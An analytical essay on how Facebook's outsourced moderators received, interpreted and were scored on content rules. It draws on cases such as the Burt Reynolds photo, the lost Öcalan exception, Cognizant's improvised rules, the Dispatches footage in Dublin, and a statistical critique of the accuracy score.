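| 5 | Images and videos of harmful viral challenges had to come down, but text condemning a challenge could stay | Judge the footage and the words separately |
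| 6 | Challenges with guns or flammable liquids counted as high risk; those that caused bruises (even severe ones), superficial wounds, severe coughing or damage to property counted as low risk | Estimate how badly a stunt could hurt someone |

Later slides covered hate organisations, material from banned terrorist groups, and advertisements for prostitution in Facebook Groups.

These changes all seem reasonable. Someone had presumably noticed that moderators were deleting harmless pictures of cannibals, and teenagers had presumably found a new way to injure themselves. But the changes were hard to remember. A moderator might go six months without seeing a picture of a cannibal, and in that time Facebook would have sent out about 13 more decks. Each deck covered whatever had changed recently, so its title or main subject was a poor guide to what else was in it. BuzzFeed News found a change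 to the rules on selling animals in an update that was mostly about eating disorders and self-harm.

Adding each change to a searchable rulebook would solve much of this, and Facebook told the Oversight Board in 2021 that it did write updates into the reviewing software. But a search only helps if the new text replaces the old. One moderator told BuzzFeed News that the guidelines allowed posts by people who were clearly selling marijuana but didn't say it was for sale. Facebook later sent an update telling moderators to delete these posts because of "the spirit of the policy". The moderator complained that nobody could reconcile the spirit of the policy with its wording. Facebook had written yes-or-no rules so that moderators wouldn't have to consider what a rule was for, but it was now asking them to do that for one kind of post while keeping the old test.

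### The Burt Reynolds photograph

Facebook's handling of one famous picture shows how long a decision could take to reach the people applying it.

- **Thursday 6 September 2018.** The American actor Burt Reynolds died, and fans posted his 1972 centrefold from *Cosmopolitan*, in which he lies naked on a bearskin rug with one arm across his crotch. The picture broke Facebook's nudity rules twice. It showed pubic hair, and the rules allowed only an object, and not a part of someone's body, to cover the genitals. Moderators deleted it. Users complained that it had vanished from their tributes, as Business Standard's *Facebook apologises for removing Burt Reynolds' Cosmopolitan photos from users posts* (2018) reports, and news sites took up the story.
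- **Friday 7 September.** Facebook apologised and promised to restore the picture. According to Fox News' *Facebook apologizes for removing late Burt Reynolds Cosmo photo, restores image*, a spokesperson said that it "does not break our standards". Facebook blamed its automated nudity detection.
- **Monday 10 or Tuesday 11 September.** Moderators at vendors including Cognizant and Accenture learned that Facebook had made an exception for the picture. BuzzFeed News puts this "four days later", which could mean four days after the removals or after the apology.
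- **September 2019.** Katie Notopoulos, the BuzzFeed News reporter, posted the picture on Instagram, which Facebook owns and which had the same rules. Software removed it within seconds. She appealed, and Instagram restored it.

Facebook's explanations aren't quite consistent. A picture that didn't break the standards wouldn't have needed an exception, and moderators who deleted it were following the rules they had. Software may well have removed many of the copies, as Facebook said, but moderators made the same decision for the same reason. After Friday's apology, they were still applying a rule that the company had publicly set aside for this picture. BuzzFeed News writes that they spent "untold hours" on deletions, which doesn't show how long the work took. Most of the tributes were probably posted in the first day or two.

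The weekend may explain part of the delay. Facebook's press office could answer a journalist directly, but an instruction to moderators had to go through operations staff and managers at several firms. A log with a row for each decision and a column for each site would have shown the gap on the Friday, because it would have had a time for Facebook's public statement and blanks for Cognizant and Accenture. The log would also have needed a column for the software, which a year later was still deleting a picture that Facebook had told its human reviewers to allow.

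### Errors that stayed in the files

In spring 2018, Facebook banned any positive mention of Ma Ba Tha, an extremist group in Myanmar that had used the site since 2014 to incite violence against Muslims. The United Nations had accused Facebook of making a genocide worse, and employees cited the ban to The New York Times as evidence that the company had responded well. Months later, activists in Myanmar were still finding many posts supporting the group.

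The newspaper found a possible reason in the leaked files, where Facebook's guidelines on hate speech in Myanmar still included an instruction not to remove posts supporting Ma Ba Tha. Facebook corrected the guidelines only after the newspaper asked about them. Moderators who followed them would have left up posts that headquarters believed it had banned, although nobody has shown how many posts stayed up for this reason.

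As after the Las Vegas shooting, moderators had two contradictory instructions, but here both came from official documents and the conflict lasted for months. Facebook could have prevented this by keeping an index of every document that mentioned a banned group and revising them all when the group's status changed. Even a text search for "Ma Ba Tha" would have found the mistake, but the lack of a master file made it less likely that anyone would run one.

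Facebook hadn't revised its file on the Balkans since 2016. The file described Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb general, as a fugitive, and had little on the ultranationalist groups that were stirring up political violence. Jasmin Mujanovic, a specialist on the region, thought it dangerously out of date. A review date on each file, with a named person responsible for it, would have drawn attention to the two years of neglect. It might not have caught the mistake about Mladić, whom Serbia had arrested five years before the last revision, so someone who knew the region also needed to check the file.

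### The exception that went missing

Turkey has imprisoned Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), on the island of Imrali since 1999. The PKK has used violence in pursuit of an independent Kurdish state, and the United States, the European Union and Turkey class it as a terrorist organisation. Öcalan and the PKK were both on Facebook's list of dangerous people and groups, so moderators removed posts that supported them. In 2017, partly because of international concern about Öcalan's solitary confinement, Facebook wrote an exception that allowed users to discuss the prison conditions of people on the list.

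The following year, Facebook switched to a new review system and failed to transfer the exception. It also hadn't shared the text with its whole policy team. A copy remained in an annex to the training material, but moderators would have had trouble finding it during ordinary work. Newton reports that Facebook also merged Known Questions into the internal guidelines in 2018. The exception may have been lost in the same reorganisation, though neither Newton nor the Oversight Board connects the two.

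Nobody noticed for three years that the exception was missing. The Oversight Board's decision on the case, *Öcalan's isolation*, gives the sequence of events. On 25 January 2021, an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan and encouraged people to talk about ending his isolation. Software flagged the post, and a moderator removed it on 12 February as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK. A second moderator agreed. The user appealed to the Board, which took the case in April, and Facebook found the exception while preparing to explain the removal. It restored the post on 23 April.

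Accuracy scores depended on agreement between reviewers, which didn't help find the missing rule because two moderators had independently given the same wrong answer. Facebook was also slow to act once it knew the rule was missing. By 29 June, more than two months after it restored the post, it still hadn't put the exception back into the moderators' guidance. In August it promised to do so within two weeks, and in November it reported that it had sent updated guidance to moderation teams worldwide.

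The Board thought the post should have stayed up even without the exception, because the user had called for discussion and peaceful protest and hadn't endorsed the PKK or violence. On this view, Facebook's definition of "support" was too loose to begin with, and moderators needed the exception mainly to avoid wrongly removing posts like this one. The Board also criticized Facebook for never publishing the exception, which left users unaware that they could cite it.

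Checking every piece of guidance in the old system against the new one would have caught the loss at the time of the switch. Facebook could also have kept a set of sample posts with known answers and tested moderators on them afterwards. If moderators had deleted a post about a prisoner's solitary confinement, someone would have gone looking for the exception. This test would have worked even though a copy of the exception still existed in the annex, because it shows whether moderators can find and use a rule.

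Facebook told the Board that it was "not technically feasible" to work out how many other posts it had wrongly removed, and that it didn't measure errors for individual exceptions. In February 2022, Meta said that its review systems also didn't record why a post had been left up. Moderators had to name the rule that a deleted post broke, but not the exception that allowed a post to stay up. If they had recorded exceptions, Facebook could have seen the use of the 2017 exception fall to almost nothing after the switch.

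The Board also worried about Facebook's software, which learned from moderators' decisions, and recommended removing the mistaken decisions from its training data. Facebook refused, saying that the software learned only from moderators' answers to the review questions, and that the exception had been in the reference material, not in those questions. This doesn't really meet the objection, because a moderator who didn't know about the exception would have answered that a permitted post broke the rules, and by Facebook's own account that answer could become training data. Facebook may have had other grounds for thinking the effect was small, but it gave the Board no figures.

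Facebook had already begun checking whether it had lost any other policies, and the Board recommended that it publish the results, describing each lost policy and how long it had been missing. In February 2022 Meta reported that it had finished the check and that reviewers were correctly applying all its established policies. It had found and fixed two pieces of outdated guidance in training materials, but it didn't say what they were. Meta judged that they had made little or no difference, because moderators had newer, more detailed guidance on the same subjects. That is plausible if moderators relied on the newer guidance, but in 2018 some had told The New York Times that they used the training files every day.

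## How vendors interpreted unclear rules

Moderators who had the latest rules still met posts that no rule clearly covered. One told BuzzFeed News that Facebook wrote its policies for most posts and relied on later clarifications for the rest, which "requires quick communication". When Facebook answered slowly or not at all, someone at the vendor had to decide, and moderators applied that decision as they applied Facebook's own rules.

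### Where a question went

Officially, moderators could escalate posts to specialists on Facebook's operations and policy teams, get guidance from managers at their office, and ask policy experts questions at weekly check-ins, Silver wrote in 2018. She also accepted that moderators' judgments could vary where a policy wasn't prescriptive enough.

In Phoenix, questions that subject matter experts couldn't answer went through a team leader's spreadsheet to Cognizant's policy team, which could settle them itself or wait for Facebook. Facebook was slow to answer and often never did.

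Working closer to Facebook didn't solve the problem. An Accenture team in Facebook's Austin offices looked for inconsistent decisions, which might mean that a rule needed clarifying, but one member still complained of "a communication bottleneck going both directions".

Facebook couldn't have answered every moderator's question. If each of its 15,000 moderators had asked one a week, each of the 100 or so people on the policy team would have had about 150 a week to answer. Vendors therefore had to filter the questions, ideally by merging duplicates and sending Facebook the ones that affected the most posts. In the three cases that follow, all from Cognizant, the question was urgent and affected a great many posts, but the answer still came late.

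### Three cases at Cognizant

The American rapper XXXTentacion died in a shooting in June 2018. He was awaiting trial, accused of domestic battery against his pregnant girlfriend and of falsely imprisoning her. Some users mocked his death, and others called him an abuser.

Facebook let moderators delete a cruel or insensitive post, mark it as cruel (which blurred the image and sent the user a warning), mark it as insensitive (which only sent the warning), or leave it alone. Moderators were normally supposed to mark posts mocking a death as cruel, but Facebook made an exception for mockery of people convicted of a violent or sexual crime.

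Moderators raised the problem with their team leaders, who told them to keep marking mockery as cruel, even if the post suggested that the man being mocked was an abuser. A former moderator remembered colleagues also deleting posts that simply condemned domestic abusers, because "we thought that counted as mocking somehow".

Cognizant's leaders eventually reported the trend to Facebook, which told them that users could mock XXXTentacion's death because he was a "violent criminal". Moderators then stopped marking such posts, including jokes about murder in general that used him as the punchline. One former moderator said that it "went shockingly far in the other direction".

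Facebook's answer contradicted its own rule, since no court had convicted him. It may have served the purpose of the exception, which was presumably to let people speak harshly of violent men. But moderators can look up a conviction. Without one, they have to judge whether an accusation is true before treating someone as a "violent criminal". The next time someone died while awaiting trial, moderators wouldn't have known whether to follow the rule or Facebook's answer. Facebook could have prevented the worst mistakes more simply by leaving the exception as it was and telling moderators that criticising a dead man for what he had allegedly done wasn't mockery.

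John McCain, the Arizona senator and 2008 Republican presidential candidate, died of a brain tumour two months later, aged 81. Users posted memes mocking the tumour. Facebook's rules treated mockery of a "premature" death differently from mockery of other deaths, but didn't define "premature". One moderator thought people were treating every death as premature, including that of the singer Aretha Franklin, who had died of a pancreatic tumour at 76. Another, who worked on appeals, remembered an office debate about whether McCain's death could be premature when he had outlived the average American man.

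Facebook also banned mockery of people with serious illnesses, so moderators marked those posts as cruel too. One was a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, "Trump Bestows Medal Of Honor On McCain's Tumor", although the joke is mainly at Trump's expense.

Moderators told BuzzFeed News that Cognizant's managers did not ask Facebook what "premature death" meant until after McCain's televised funeral. The early delay was therefore Cognizant's. Facebook then took a few more months to define the term in its policy: "Death caused by external forces (e.g. accidents, murders, suicide, etc.)". Under this definition, users could mock McCain for dying but not for having cancer.

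Under this odd definition, a student who dies of leukaemia hasn't died prematurely, but a 95-year-old killed by a falling tree has. It is at least easy to apply, since news reports usually give the cause of death. Facebook could have written it in advance, and the XXXTentacion case had already shown that its rules on mocking the dead were unclear.

On 25 June 2019, the top news story was a photograph of a Salvadoran father and his toddler daughter who had drowned while trying to enter the United States. Facebook told moderators to mark images of violent death as disturbing, which put a blurred cover over them. One moderator overheard a colleague argue that the deaths were not violent because nobody had drowned the pair.

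More than 24 hours after the photograph first appeared, Cognizant's leaders posted an instruction to treat the deaths as violent and mark the picture as disturbing. The next morning they extended the decision to a famous photograph of a Syrian boy who had drowned in 2015, which moderators had been leaving uncovered under an exception for newsworthy images.

The moderators were arguing about whether drowning counts as violent, which had little to do with the purpose of the rule. Facebook presumably wanted to warn people before they saw a distressing picture of a dead child, and the picture is equally distressing either way. Covering both photographs was at least consistent. But BuzzFeed News doesn't report whether Facebook approved either instruction. If Cognizant decided alone, users could have found the picture blurred when moderators in Phoenix reviewed it and uncovered when another vendor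 did.

Delays matter more in cases like these than in most of Facebook's rule-making, because most posts about a death appear soon after it. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of posts halves each day. An answer that takes one day comes too late for half of the posts, one that takes two days for three quarters, and one that takes four days for about 94 per cent. The jokes about McCain must have nearly stopped by the time Facebook defined "premature death".

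### Rules made at the sites

Cognizant's managers eventually asked Facebook about XXXTentacion and "premature death", but sometimes a vendor's staff settled unclear rules themselves. Facebook's Community Standards didn't explicitly ban erotic asphyxiation, so a team leader in Phoenix told moderators to allow images of choking unless the fingers depressed the skin of the neck. Three former moderators described this rule to Newton.

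The team leader had written the kind of rule that Facebook preferred, with a visible feature and a yes-or-no answer. It may be a reasonable rule, since dented skin suggests real pressure. But he had no way of knowing whether Facebook wanted to remove every image of choking during sex as dangerous, or to allow them all as acts between consenting adults. Facebook discussed its own rules with staff from many offices and sent them to every vendor, so someone could object. If Facebook and the other sites never heard of the team leader's test, nobody there could correct it.

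A moderator told The New York Times that everyone in their office had to approve posts in languages nobody present could read. The newspaper suggested that this rule may have contributed to violence in Sri Lanka and Myanmar, where moderators routinely left up posts that encouraged ethnic cleansing. The evidence for a connection is thin, because only one anonymous moderator described the rule and the newspaper doesn't name the office or the languages it handled.

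Facebook replied that any such practice would break its rules, which included procedures for posts in unfamiliar languages. Silver had described one of these procedures, getting help from translation companies. Justin Osofsky, the vice president in charge of the contracts, said that any corner-cutting probably came from midlevel managers at the vendors acting on their own.

Osofsky may well be right that nobody at Facebook ordered moderators to approve posts they couldn't read. But he seems to have been guessing, which fits the newspaper's finding that Facebook knew little about what happened inside vendors that largely monitored themselves. His answer doesn't explain why a manager would invent such a rule. Approving a post cleared it from the queue at once, while translation took time, and Facebook aimed to deal with most reports within 24 hours. A manager behind on that target had a good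 reason to approve posts, whether or not anyone at Facebook knew about it. In BuzzFeed News, Sarah T. Roberts, who studies content moderators at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the arrangement to clothing companies losing track of their factories.

Facebook's own wording could also push a site towards a rule that the company hadn't intended. One slide on India told moderators to "look out for" the phrase "Free Kashmir", a common and legal slogan among activists. Facebook told The New York Times that moderators were only meant to give such posts extra scrutiny. But the slides also warned that ignoring violations could get Facebook blocked in India. To a manager who had to turn "look out for" into an instruction, deleting a few slogans would have looked much safer than risking a nationwide block.

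### What *Dispatches* filmed in Dublin

Most of the evidence about site-made rules comes from people's memories, but there is also film of CPL's site in Dublin. Firecrest Films sent an undercover reporter to work there as a moderator in early 2018 for *Dispatches*, a documentary series on Britain's Channel 4. The programme aired on 17 July. Channel 4's *Dispatches investigation reveals how Facebook moderates content* summarises what the reporter learned from trainers and colleagues. Facebook (2018) responded to the programme's findings in a letter to the producers a week before the broadcast, and later published a transcript of an interview with Richard Allan, one of its vice presidents for policy.

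| Subject | What the reporter learned in Dublin | Facebook's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon about drowning a girl whose first boyfriend is Black | A training example of a post to leave up | It broke the rules on hate speech |
| Hateful jokes that no friend reports | These are fine | Untrue, and at odds with Facebook's values |
| Abuse of Muslim immigrants | Allowed, although abuse of Muslims isn't | "Muslim immigrants get out of Britain" could stay; a post about "stinking Muslim immigrants" would come down unless it condemned the abuse |
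| Users who look younger than 13 | Do nothing unless they admit their age | Check the profile if someone has reported the user as underage; otherwise do nothing |
| Video of a man beating a toddler | A training example of a post to leave up behind a warning | Moderators should have removed it once the child was safe |
| Video of schoolgirls fighting, with a caption condemning it | Leave it up behind a warning | Correct, until the girl or a parent asked for its removal |

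Staff in Dublin had therefore got some of Facebook's rules wrong but applied others much as Facebook intended. Allan defended the distinction about immigrants in the transcript (Facebook, 2018), saying that the phrase about leaving Britain was "right on that line" and that Facebook had decided not to treat it as hate speech so that people could argue about immigration. But the trainers had broadened this distinction between political opinion and abuse into a rule that moderators could ignore racial abuse of immigrants.

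The trainer's advice on children sounded worse than the rule Facebook described. Without an admission that a user was underage, he said, "we just like pretend that we are blind". Yet the two rules often had the same result. Facebook wrote that a moderator who came across an apparently underage user while reviewing a post about self-harm had been right not to act on the account, because nobody had reported the user's age. Facebook's description of its rule isn't entirely clear either. Channel 4 reports that the company confirmed the need for an admission, but Facebook's letter doesn't mention it.

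Facebook soon abandoned the rule. On the day of the broadcast, Bickert (2018) wrote in *Working to Keep Facebook Safe* that moderators would now put a hold on any account they had strong reason to think belonged to a child under 13, whatever the original report was about. The trainers in Dublin already knew what the old rule meant in practice, because they were teaching new moderators to ignore users who looked about ten years old. Either nobody had told Facebook's policy team, or somebody had and the team didn't act until a television crew asked.

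Facebook allowed videos like the one of the toddler only while the child was still in danger and sharing the video might lead to a rescue. A neighbour in Malaysia had recognised the boy in 2012, but a moderator in Dublin couldn't have learned from the video that he was now safe. Facebook expected front-line moderators to mark such videos as disturbing and escalate them to its own safety team, which could check. The programme's interviewer told Allan that CPL hadn't escalated this one, and Allan said he would have to look into it.

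Facebook also gave inconsistent accounts of what had happened to the video. In its letter, it said that it had removed the video once it knew the child was safe and had blocked new copies ever since. Three weeks later, according to Oireachtas (2018), the record of a hearing in the Irish parliament, Facebook said that it should have removed the video in 2012 but had done so only when *Dispatches* pointed it out. The trainers were therefore teaching moderators with a video that should have been removed six years earlier.

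Facebook's explanation for the training material changed too. In July, Allan said the examples came from "old training decks". At the hearing on 1 August, Facebook said CPL had altered its slides, according to The Irish Times. Silicon Republic's *Facebook apologises for content moderation issues at Dublin base* (2018) reports that the committee heard CPL had done this without Facebook's knowledge. Both explanations could be true if CPL had added examples to an old Facebook deck. CPL said little in public. In a statement quoted in The Journal's *'A very serious breach of trust'* (2018), it said it had reviewed its processes with Facebook and begun making changes where appropriate.

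Even if CPL altered every slide, Facebook had several chances to notice. It told the producers that it had a manager devoted to CPL, its staff regularly inspected the firm's performance, and its policy team often spoke to CPL's workers. Timmy Dooley, a member of the committee, made a similar point in The Journal's *'The time for apologies is over'* (2018), saying he could have accepted ignorance as an excuse if the material had only just come to light, "but this material was part of the training manual". Facebook insisted that it wasn't throwing CPL "under a bus", and accepted full responsibility.

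Facebook retrained CPL's trainers, sent its own experts to CPL's office for at least six months, and began auditing the previous six months of quality checks. Its policy staff would now hold two training sessions a week and a weekly discussion of difficult subjects such as hate speech. CPL had 14 trainers for about 650 people, so one trainer using a bad example could mislead dozens of moderators.

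Facebook told the committee that it had also revised the training material for every site in the world, and that it alone had drafted and approved the new versions. That suggests other vendors had also been able to write or edit their own. But questions still went unanswered after the changes, at least in Phoenix. McCain died less than a month after the hearing, and the long silences over Christmas 2018 came several months after these promises.

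### Why questions stayed at the sites

Every moderator Newton asked said that Cognizant's managers discouraged them from raising questions with Facebook, apparently because they feared that too many would annoy the client. Joshua Sklar, a former Accenture moderator in Austin, told reporters for an investigation published in The Irish Times that moderators risked a reprimand if they contacted Facebook directly about a problem with content. He thought this made Facebook slower to learn about problems and respond to them. Facebook said that anyone reviewing content could escalate concerns.

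These statements don't necessarily conflict. Facebook may have given every moderator permission to escalate, while Accenture punished those who did it without going through their managers. Most large firms want staff to report problems to their own managers first. But the managers had reasons not to pass the questions on. People at Accenture called Facebook a "diamond client", and the executives who ran the account thought it was too lucrative to lose. A list of unresolved questions could make a vendor look as if it didn't understand the work, while a rule invented on site wouldn't attract attention unless it caused a serious mistake.

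Individual moderators had even less reason to ask about unclear rules. Asking took time, and managers in Phoenix watched how many posts each person reviewed. Some moderators told The New York Times that their pay depended on speed and accuracy. Auditors rechecked only about 4 per cent of a Phoenix moderator's decisions, so they would probably never see a guess. If a moderator asked and Facebook replied, the answer would mostly help other people. One moderator told the newspaper that there was little incentive to report new threats or gaps in the rules.

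Cognizant's non-disclosure agreements also kept moderators from getting help outside the company. Moderators in Phoenix couldn't discuss their work or even acknowledge that Facebook was the client. The agreements had some justification, because angry users might have gone after moderators, and moderators saw people's private posts. But they also stopped moderators from asking a friend what a slang word meant in a particular post, or telling an outside expert that a rule made no sense. For similar reasons, Cognizant banned pens and paper from the moderation floor, so moderators couldn't write down the answers they got.

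In Phoenix, this gave unusual power to the one middle manager who did most of the interpreting. A moderator told BuzzFeed News that "the entire operation is leaning on one guy's understanding". Cognizant didn't answer questions about the training he and the rest of the policy team had received.

When a thousand moderators follow one manager's reading of a rule, they treat similar posts alike, but mistakes are harder to find. Disagreements among moderators guessing separately would have shown that a rule was unclear, whereas moderators who all followed the same misreading would have agreed with each other. Facebook could then have discovered the mistake only by comparing Phoenix with other sites or rechecking the posts itself.

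In 2019 Facebook told BuzzFeed News that it had introduced a way for outside moderators to suggest policy changes to the company, which it presented as the direct line they had long needed. This would have let moderators bypass managers who were afraid of annoying Facebook, but it wouldn't have given a moderator with hundreds of posts to review any more time to write suggestions.

### The spirit of the policy

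Moderators especially needed a way to get questions answered because Facebook didn't always mean its rules literally. It told them to delete posts by obvious marijuana sellers who hadn't said the drug was for sale, citing "the spirit of the policy". One moderator couldn't reconcile this with "what the policy actually states".

Facebook had a good reason to want these posts removed. Sellers can easily learn not to write "for sale", and no list of forbidden phrases will catch every way of hinting at a sale. A moderator who considers the rule's purpose can catch most of these hints, but judging posts by the rule's purpose went against Facebook's usual instruction to follow the wording.

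Following a rule's purpose and following its wording can both work if people know which to do, but Facebook's approach varied from case to case. It went by purpose for the marijuana posts and for XXXTentacion, whom it treated as a criminal although he didn't meet the written condition. Moderators went by the wording when they left up the post about sterilising autistic people, and when they ignored children who hadn't admitted their age. Facebook also put the wording first when it defined "premature death" and told moderators to disregard the term's ordinary meaning.

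The moderators had no general instruction about when to depart from the written rules. Suppose that, after the marijuana update, a moderator saw a post that seemed to offer an animal for sale without saying so. A careful moderator could defend leaving the post up if the written rule allowed it, on the grounds that the update was another exception, limited to drugs, or deleting it on the grounds that the update was an example of how to read all the rules on sales.

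Facebook could have avoided this by telling moderators to follow the wording every time and to escalate a post if the result seemed clearly wrong. Only Facebook would then have made exceptions to the wording, and it could have told every site about each exception and what it covered. In the XXXTentacion case, the exception could have been limited to posts about that one man's alleged violence, and excluded jokes about murder. This would have required managers to pass questions up and Facebook to answer them within hours. At Cognizant, a moderator might not learn that Facebook had wanted the other reading until an auditor marked the decision wrong.

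## What the accuracy score measured

Facebook told Cognizant and its other vendors to put the accuracy score above everything else. Despite its name, the score measured only how often an auditor agreed with a moderator about a small sample of posts.

### The audit in Phoenix

Each week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions each moderator made, and an auditor rechecked them. Newton, who describes the audit through a moderator he calls Miguel, doesn't give a formula for combining the auditors' verdicts with Facebook's own rechecks. In the short term, though, a decision counted as an error if the auditor judged it wrong.

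If Miguel deleted a post that deserved it but picked the wrong rule as his reason, he lost a point, just as he would have for leaving it up. The reason was useful to Facebook because moderators' answers helped train its software, as it told the Oversight Board in 2021. But a post removed for bullying instead of hate speech is still removed, so in this respect the score understated how often moderators reached the right outcome.

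Facebook's accuracy target was 95 per cent. Cognizant's Phoenix site never held that level for long. Its score was usually in the high 80s or low 90s, and was about 92 in February 2019. A moderator whose own score fell below 95 risked dismissal. If individual scores were similar to the site's, the typical moderator was below 95, and managers had grounds to dismiss almost anyone they chose.

A few months later, the local newspaper Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, regularly missed a higher target of 98 per cent, and that its score of 92 was the lowest of any Facebook site in North America. Outsource Accelerator, which covers the outsourcing industry, describes the 98 per cent target as contractual, and Barrett gives 98 as Facebook's usual goal for a site. At Accenture, by contrast, employees told reporters that moderators could be fired for making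 mistakes more than 5 per cent of the time, according to The Irish Times.

The most likely explanation is that Facebook required a vendor to average 98 per cent across a site, while each moderator had to score at least 95. The two figures are compatible, since a site can average 98 only if most of its moderators score well above 95. But this doesn't explain why Newton gives 95 as the target Cognizant kept missing in Phoenix. Facebook may have raised the target that spring, or the sites may have had different terms. The minimum for individual moderators may also have varied. Christopher Gray and Sean Burke, who both moderated for CPL in Dublin, said they lost their jobs when their scores slipped to the mid-90s.

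The accuracy score covered only posts that reached moderators, and leaving up a harmless post counted as much as removing a harmful one. The score was easy to misunderstand, and WCVU's *Report Facebook Has Issues With a Moderation Site in Tampa Florida* (2019), a radio station's summary, wrongly describes the site as "filtering out just 92 percent of the bad stuff".

Most posts in the queue were harmless, according to a policy manager in Phoenix. Suppose 10 posts in every 100 break the rules. A moderator who approved everything would score 90 per cent. One who removed five of the ten, and made no other mistakes, would score 95 and meet the target while leaving up half of the posts that broke the rules. Facebook could have detected this by scoring each moderator separately on the posts that broke the rules and the posts that didn't.

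### Good weeks and bad weeks

One week's sample of 55 posts is too small to judge a moderator by. To score at least 95 per cent, he can make at most two errors, meaning decisions the auditor disagrees with. If the auditor would agree with exactly 95 per cent of all his decisions, the chance of exactly *k* errors in *n* posts is C(*n*, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(*n*−*k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* posts from *n*. For 55 posts, the chance is 6.0 per cent for no errors, 17.2 per cent for one and 24.5 per cent for two, or 47.7 per cent in total. A moderator who exactly meets the target would therefore score below it in about 52 per cent of weeks.

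The same method gives the other figures in this table. The last column pools four weeks of samples.

| Share of all decisions an auditor would agree with | Chance of scoring below 95% on 55 posts | Chance of scoring below 95% on 220 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 52% | 42% |
| 92% | 83% | 94% |

If a site had 1,000 moderators who all deserved 98 per cent, about 100 of them would score below 95 in any given week. A moderator who deserved 92 would pass about one week in six. Pooling four weeks of results would almost always distinguish a moderator who deserved 98 from one who deserved 92, but it would help little in judging one who deserved exactly 95.

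The calculation assumes that Facebook drew posts independently and at random, that a moderator was equally likely to make a mistake on each, and that Cognizant scored every week separately. Newton confirms the random draw. Real scores probably varied more than the table suggests, because people upload the same video or meme many times, and a moderator who misunderstood it could lose several points for the same mistake. Cognizant may also have looked at longer periods before dismissing anyone, since it first offered coaching and a remedial programme. Three former moderators told Newton that the programme was often a pretext for getting rid of people.

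A difference of one post in the sample size could also change whether a moderator passed. Three errors in 60 posts is exactly 95 per cent, but three errors in 59 is slightly less. If Facebook always drew 60 posts, the moderator who deserved 95 would fall short in about 35 per cent of weeks instead of 52.

### Agreement and intent

Miguel had a different objection. "This number is fake," he told Newton. If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, he said, Cognizant was "correct" because they had agreed.

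His example shows the difference between reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Two people who both let the heroin seller stay have given a reliable answer, but not a valid one if Facebook wanted drug dealers off its site. They might both have missed the sale, or both followed the wording of a rule, as moderators did when they left up posts by marijuana sellers who hadn't written that the drug was for sale. The score would be the same in either case.

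Miguel went too far in calling the accuracy score fake. If a moderator and an auditor give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so a site where they often disagree is certainly making mistakes. A high score is much weaker evidence that a site is doing well.

The gap between a moderator's accuracy score and how often his decisions match the policy's intent depends on the auditor. Suppose the two agree on 95 per cent of posts, and the auditor reads the policy as intended on 90 per cent, whether or not they agree. The moderator's decision matches the intent when he agrees with an auditor who is right, which happens on 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 per cent of posts. Because there are only two possible answers, it also matches when he disagrees with an auditor who is wrong, which happens on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 per cent. His decisions therefore match the intent on 86 per cent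 of posts, although his score is 95 per cent.

This assumes that the moderator is no more or less likely to disagree when the auditor is wrong. If he disagreed only when the auditor was wrong, 95 per cent of his decisions would match intent, and if he disagreed only when the auditor was right, 85 per cent would. Phoenix was probably nearer the lower figure. Moderators and auditors there worked from the same policy team's explanations, so they would have shared the team's misreadings and disagreed mostly over careless mistakes. The 90 per cent figure for the auditor is invented, and a lower one makes the gap between the score and the match with intent much wider. If the auditor understood the policy only 70 per cent of the time, the moderator would match intent on 68 per cent of posts and still score 95.

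Facebook's own check on the auditors was meant to catch this kind of problem, and its employees were at least less likely to share a vendor's misreadings. But they too compared decisions with the written rules. By Miguel's account of those rules, a moderator who removed "Autistic people should be sterilized" instead of leaving it up had made an error. If a yes-or-no test served its purpose poorly, moderators, auditors and Facebook could agree perfectly without anyone noticing the flaw.

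Some posts may not have had a single correct label. In *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), Facebook explained why it wasn't ready to publish accuracy rates, which a group of outside experts had recommended publishing. It said reasonable people might disagree about whether some posts broke the rules, so a moderator's accuracy in labelling them could be difficult to define.

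Vendors still counted such posts as errors. In Dublin, Gray deleted a picture of a baby with closed eyes and limp arms and an adult's foot pressing on its chest, because he thought it showed a violent death. The auditor didn't think there was enough evidence that the baby was dead. They argued at length, the auditor marked Gray's decision as wrong, and the picture went back up. Facebook could have left disputed posts out of moderators' scores until its policy team had ruled on them, and the rulings would also have helped other moderators.

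The experts also suggested comparing moderators' decisions with how users understood the rules. Facebook declined because its research had found that users often didn't know or understand the rules. That is a fair reason not to treat users' opinions as the correct answers, but looking at where users and auditors regularly disagreed might have helped the policy team find rules whose wording had drifted from any purpose the public could recognise.

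### Protecting the score

Moderators called a successful appeal "getting the point back". Since two errors were usually acceptable and three were not, they had good reason to dispute every one. Clifford Jeudy, who worked for Cognizant in Tampa, told Barrett that he had about two-thirds of his errors overturned. If an auditor marked 6 of his 55 posts wrong, appeals at that rate would raise his score from 89 per cent to 96. This is one man's estimate, but a score that can change that much on appeal depends on how hard a moderator argues as well as how carefully they review posts.

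Cognizant later required moderators in Phoenix to get a subject matter expert's approval before an appeal could go to the auditor. This presumably saved auditors' time, but it also made it harder for moderators to point out an auditor's mistake, which might have been a sign that a rule was unclear. Moderators who had lost too many points could appeal to Facebook for a final decision, but Cognizant sometimes fired them before Facebook got through the backlog.

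Cognizant prohibited moderators from lobbying auditors, but two former auditors told Newton that it happened regularly. One, whom Newton calls Randy, said that moderators threatened him in the car park five or six times in a year. One of them was furious about a decision on whether a photograph showed a whole areola, the kind of visible detail that Facebook had expected people to agree on. Randy started bringing a concealed gun to work. In Tampa, the former moderator Debrynna Garrett remembered loud arguments over audits and occasional fist fights. An auditor in Randy's position had a reason to restore a moderator's lost point, whatever he thought of the post.

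The audits also gave moderators a reason to choose the decision that was easiest to defend. Gray could have kept his point by leaving the picture of the baby up, since the auditor wanted proof of a death and the picture didn't provide any. After a few disputes like that, a moderator would probably learn to rely on what he could point to on the screen, even when he understood what the rule was for. There is little direct testimony about this, but Miguel told Newton that he applied the policy diligently even though it often made no sense to him.

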